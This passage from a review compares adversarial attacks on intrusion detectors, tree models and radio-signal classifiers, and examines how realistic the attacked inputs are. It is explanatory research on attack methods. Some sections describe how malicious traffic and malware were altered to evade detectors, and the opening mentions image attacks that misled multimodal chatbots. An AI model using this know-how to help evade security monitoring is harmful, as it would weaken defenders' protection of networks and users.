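ZOO would be hard to use on commercial systems of this kind, because it needs a probability for every class and a chatbot usually returns only text. Attackers have used transfer instead. In a 2023 test that the paper cites, altered images misled Google's Bard 22% of the time and GPT-4V 45% of the time. These figures cannot be compared with the white-box results above, because the models, tasks and attacker's access all differed.

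## Does the ranking hold for tabular data, network traffic and radio signals?

An attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid image, but a small change to a row in a table can make it describe something impossible. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *URET* that image features are all numbers of the same kind, vary continuously and don't depend on one another. Many other inputs lack these properties.

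A network-flow record summarises a connection between two computers using a mix of counts, sizes and times, so the same L∞ budget means something different for each feature. Some features are categories, such as the protocol, and are usually encoded as one column per category, with a single 1 and the rest 0 (one-hot encoding). Others are calculated from the rest. The attacker also can't alter some features without stopping the malicious traffic from working.

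The model is often harder to attack too. Software computes the features from the raw traffic, usually in a way that gradients can't pass through, so an attacker who finds a promising set of features must still find traffic that produces it. Many models for tabular data are decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so JSMA and PGD can't attack them directly.

### A record that no network could produce

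Suppose a malicious TCP connection has the record below, and the model scales each numerical feature to between 0 and 1 using the range in brackets. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, PGD could return the values in the last column:

| Feature | Original | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Packets (0–50) | 10 | 12.5 |
| Bytes (0–100,000) | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean packet size (0–1,500 bytes) | 600 | 675 |
| Duration (0–60 seconds) | 2 | 5 |
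| Protocol is TCP | 1 | 0.95 |
| Protocol is UDP | 0 | 0.05 |

Every feature is within the budget and its valid range, but the record is impossible. It has half a packet, a mean packet size that is not the 80 bytes it should be, and a protocol that is 95% TCP and 5% UDP.

The attacker can try to repair the record. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) rounds each value towards the original, which keeps the change within the budget, and recalculates the features that depend on others. This gives 12 packets, a pure TCP connection and a mean packet size of 83 bytes. But the scaled mean has moved from 0.40 to 0.06, which is almost seven times the budget and in the opposite direction from PGD's change, so the repaired record may no longer fool the model.

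JSMA might change only the duration, raising it to 60 seconds. The attacker could produce that record by sending the same packets more slowly. JSMA might instead set the UDP column to 1 and leave the TCP column at 1, which is as impossible as PGD's record. Changing fewer features gives the attack fewer chances to break a rule, but each change is larger.

ZOO's usual test step of 0.0001 would change a count of 10 packets to 10.005. An attacker could query that value by feeding numbers straight into the model, but the smallest step possible with real traffic is one packet, or 0.02 on the scaled feature. Random search is better suited to an attacker who has to send real traffic, because it can try real alterations, such as an extra packet, and let the system recalculate all the features.

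### How many adversarial examples are invalid?

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks, including JSMA, PGD and ZOO, on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion-detection dataset. They altered only malicious traffic, then rounded the binary features and discarded any record whose protocol, service and connection flag were incompatible. For some attacks, up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. Removing the invalid examples reduced severity, their measure of an attack's damage, by between 52% and 99.8% for most attacks.

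Grini and colleagues judged JSMA the most practical attack because it changes few features, and PGD less suitable because it changes all of them. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which isn't designed to be sparse, produced the lowest share of invalid examples. Rounding may explain this, since it undoes a small change to a binary feature but not a flip from 0 to 1.

The published version of the filter accepts only TCP records, so it would discard valid examples that use other protocols. It also doesn't check arithmetic relations such as the one between bytes, packets and mean packet size, so some examples it accepts may be impossible. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* also found a large proportion of invalid examples.

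On tabular data, PGD probably produces fractional counts and totals that don't add up more often than it changes categories. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner mostly altered numerical features and left categories almost untouched on three datasets that contained both.

### JSMA loses on network traffic and wins on radio signals

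Two studies compare JSMA with PGD on data other than images and reach opposite rankings. Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, attacked a neural network that sorts connections from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset into 15 classes. They made the examples on a smaller substitute network, so the results measure transfer:

| Attack | Stated limit | Accuracy left |
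|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| JSMA | Strength 0.1, no norm limit | 81% |
| FGSM | L∞, 0.2 | 54% |
| PGD | L∞, 0.3, 100 steps | 46% |
| BIM | L∞, 0.3, 100 steps | 45% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Minimises L2 | 36% |

The table can't show which attack makes better use of a given budget, although JSMA looks by far the weakest. PGD could move each of the 58 features by up to 0.3 of its range, a change with an L2 length of up to 0.3 × √58, or 2.3. Moving five features all the way from 0 to 1 gives about the same length. The study doesn't report how many features JSMA changed or how many rounds it ran.

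Awad and colleagues tried to keep the traffic functional by removing about 20 features they considered essential, so that no attack could alter them. The classifier couldn't use those features either, and the values of the 58 that remained could still contradict one another.

The ranking almost disappeared once the network was defended. With each of the four defences, accuracy was between 77% and 84% under every attack, and it stayed at about 81% under JSMA. The adversarial examples still came from the undefended substitute, so these results show only that the old examples stopped working. A new PGD attack might still succeed.

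The radio study concerns frequency hopping, in which a transmitter keeps switching frequency to avoid interference. An opponent could use a neural network to identify the signal and jam it. Zhu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Classification and Identification of Frequency-Hopping Signals Based on Jacobi Salient Map*, simulated four such signals at different noise levels and attacked three networks. They used an untargeted JSMA and their own variant, which changes the most salient 8% of points together and limits the change to each point. The table shows success rates in per cent:

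| Network | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | Batch variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTCNN2 | 60.1 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| CLDNN | 59.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| ResNet | 62.1 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

JSMA beat PGD on all three networks, and its altered signals were more similar to the originals. The networks' average confidence in the wrong class was also higher with JSMA, at 79 to 81% compared with 64 to 70% for PGD. However, JSMA took 6 to 24 times as long per signal.

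Zhu and colleagues don't report PGD's budget, and the ordinary JSMA had no limit on the change to each point. PGD's success rates are also suspiciously low. Random guessing among four signals would be wrong 75% of the time, and a white-box attack with a reasonable budget should do much better than that. The batch variant is better evidence for sparse attacks because it did as well as ordinary JSMA even with a limit on each point. But without knowing that limit or PGD's budget, we can't tell whether the comparison with PGD was fair.

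Radio samples are more like pixels than like the columns of a flow record, so half-packets and mixed protocols aren't a problem. The signal still has to carry its message, but the study doesn't test whether the intended receiver could decode it.

### Why ZOO fails on decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether a connection has more than 12 packets. Its output changes only when a feature crosses one of these thresholds. XGBoost, a widely used method, adds up the outputs of many trees, so its output is also flat between thresholds. ZOO's small test changes therefore usually leave the score unchanged, as with the rounding defence described earlier.

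*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compared ZOO with Square Attack on XGBoost and on random forests, which average many trees. The budget ran from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, and the table shows accuracy averaged over that range:

| Dataset | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
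| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Square Attack did far better than ZOO against XGBoost and needed fewer queries. On the phishing data it used 150 per input, while ZOO used 980. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore make XGBoost look almost perfectly robust. ZOO worked somewhat better on the forests, probably because averaging many deep trees produces more and smaller jumps in the score.

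The researchers gave ZOO up to ten times as many steps on the phishing data, and the result for XGBoost didn't change. They conclude that the failure is inherent to flat outputs. But they don't report varying the size of the test change, and a larger one could cross more thresholds. The experiment shows only that more queries of the same kind don't help.

JSMA can reach a tree model only by transfer. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) made JSMA examples on a neural network and ZOO examples on a mixed group of models, then tested both on other classifiers. The traffic came from a network of cameras and similar devices under attack by Mirai, a type of malware:

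| Classifier | JSMA success | ZOO success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 90.0% | 67.8% |
| DeepNet (neural network) | 83.4% | 18.3% |
| Random forest | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| XGBoost | 7.4% | 10.3% |

JSMA was much stronger on the neural networks and slightly weaker on the trees, but the substitute models also differed, which partly affects the comparison. The paper's own attack, which used an optimised group of substitutes, fooled the forest 63% of the time and XGBoost 59%, so the low success rates on the trees don't mean that these models are safe.

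None of these comparisons includes HCLU, which needs a Gaussian process classifier, so its results on tabular data are limited to its inventors' spam and malware tests. HCLU's uncertainty limit might keep records realistic by holding them near the training data, but it can still allow impossible ones. A record with 12.5 packets, for example, can be close enough to real records for the model's uncertainty to stay low.

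### Searching only among valid inputs

URET, a toolkit by Eykholt and colleagues, prevents an attack from creating invalid examples, rather than leaving evaluators to repair or discard them afterwards. The user lists the permitted alterations, such as replacing one category with another or adding a character to a piece of text, and supplies functions that recalculate dependent features. The toolkit then searches for a sequence of alterations that changes the prediction. Its most thorough method tries every permitted alteration, keeps the few with the best scores and repeats. It needs no gradients, so it works on tree-based models as well as neural networks.

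On mortgage applications, this search was allowed at most two changes across seven categorical features. It fooled a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression every time, a decision tree 92% of the time and a boosted-tree model 58% of the time. Successful attacks needed 1.04 to 1.13 changes on average. The seven features included age, race and gender, so some of the altered records, though valid, would require an applicant to lie.

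In another test, a model used 20 numerical features of each web address to recognise those that malware generates automatically. With up to three edits per address, the thorough search succeeded 85% of the time when it followed the model's loss. When it looked for addresses whose features changed in the direction chosen by PGD, its success rate fell to 56% and its average time rose from 0.4 to 23 seconds. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that no real address could match some of PGD's targets.

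Invalid examples also make poor training data. Adversarial training on PGD's feature values raised this model's accuracy on altered names from 19% to 29%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 92% to 82%. Training on real altered names raised accuracy on altered names to 45% without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

For malware, the toolkit made changes that leave a program working, such as adding or renaming sections of the file. It produced 38 adversarial files from 93 malicious programs, with at most three changes each. On VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 60 antivirus products, the average detection rate fell from 82% for the original files to 58% for the altered ones.

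Gradient attacks can respect rules too. *TabularBench* (2024) notes that relations between features may not be differentiable, which makes ordinary gradient descent ineffective at producing valid examples. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* therefore adds a penalty for broken rules to the loss and switches to a slower, gradient-free search if the gradient attacks fail. *CaFA* (2025) learns the rules from the data and uses a logic solver to turn invalid records into valid ones. It produced more valid records that fooled the model, with less effort, than PGD and two attacks designed for constraints.

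JSMA needs less adaptation because it already chooses features one or two at a time and can skip any that the attacker must not touch. Eykholt and colleagues describe an earlier version for malware that only adds capabilities to a program, so the program still works. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) built network rules into an adaptive JSMA and tested it on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as without the rules.

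### How much success survives the rules?

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran the same attacks with and without validity rules. Their target was CatBoost, another tree method, trained to detect intrusions from two numerical features and two categories, the protocol and the connection state. The rules rounded byte counts to whole numbers and kept only one value per category. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, which need only the predicted label, ran alongside ZOO and A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 records whose prediction changed:

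| Attack | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8 | 42.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8 | 9.4 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A2PM | – | 89.2 |

Without rules to keep records valid, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The rules halved its success rate and cut Boundary Attack's by 86%. A2PM, which produces valid records from the start, fooled the model more often than either attack did without rules. It took 0.17 seconds instead of several minutes.

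Silva and colleagues also discount attacks that move records too far. HopSkipJump's typical change had a size of 147, compared with a plausible limit of about 4, so their formula multiplied its whole success rate by roughly 0.0014, reducing it from 81.8% to 0.12%. The 0.12% is therefore not the share of records that were valid successes. The fall from 81.8% to 42.9% is a better measure of how much requiring validity reduces the attack's success.

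Even that may be an underestimate. Switching a category adds 2 to the distance, so the limit of about 4 lets an attack change both the protocol and the connection state. The rules don't require the new values to be consistent with each other or the malicious traffic to still work.

Excluding invalid inputs can make a model look safer or less safe. When Silva and colleagues used only the unconstrained attacks and discounted those attacks' results, CatBoost's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100. With the constrained attacks and A2PM, it was 13.

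### Do sparse attacks really gain?

JSMA's success rates can't settle this, because its worse result on network traffic and better result on radio signals both came from tests with unequal or unknown limits. The adaptive JSMA and the mortgage test are stronger evidence, because the attacks had to follow the rules during the search and still succeeded with few changes. Sparse attacks seem to have a practical advantage here, since an attacker who changes one feature has fewer others to keep consistent.

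But an attack doesn't have to be sparse to work well. A2PM did best in the CatBoost test even though it could change every feature, and Carlini–Wagner produced fewer invalid records than JSMA on NSL-KDD. Obeying the rules during the search seems to matter more than changing few features.

L0 is also a poor measure of how much a change hinders the attacker. Adding one packet to the example connection changes the packet count, the byte count and the mean packet size, so it counts as three changed features, though it takes almost no effort. Stretching the connection from 2 seconds to 60 counts as one, but it could ruin an attack that depends on speed. A fair test would let every attack alter the same features under the same rules, and would limit the changes in units that matter to the attacker, such as bytes added or seconds of delay. None of these studies compares JSMA, PGD and ZOO this way.
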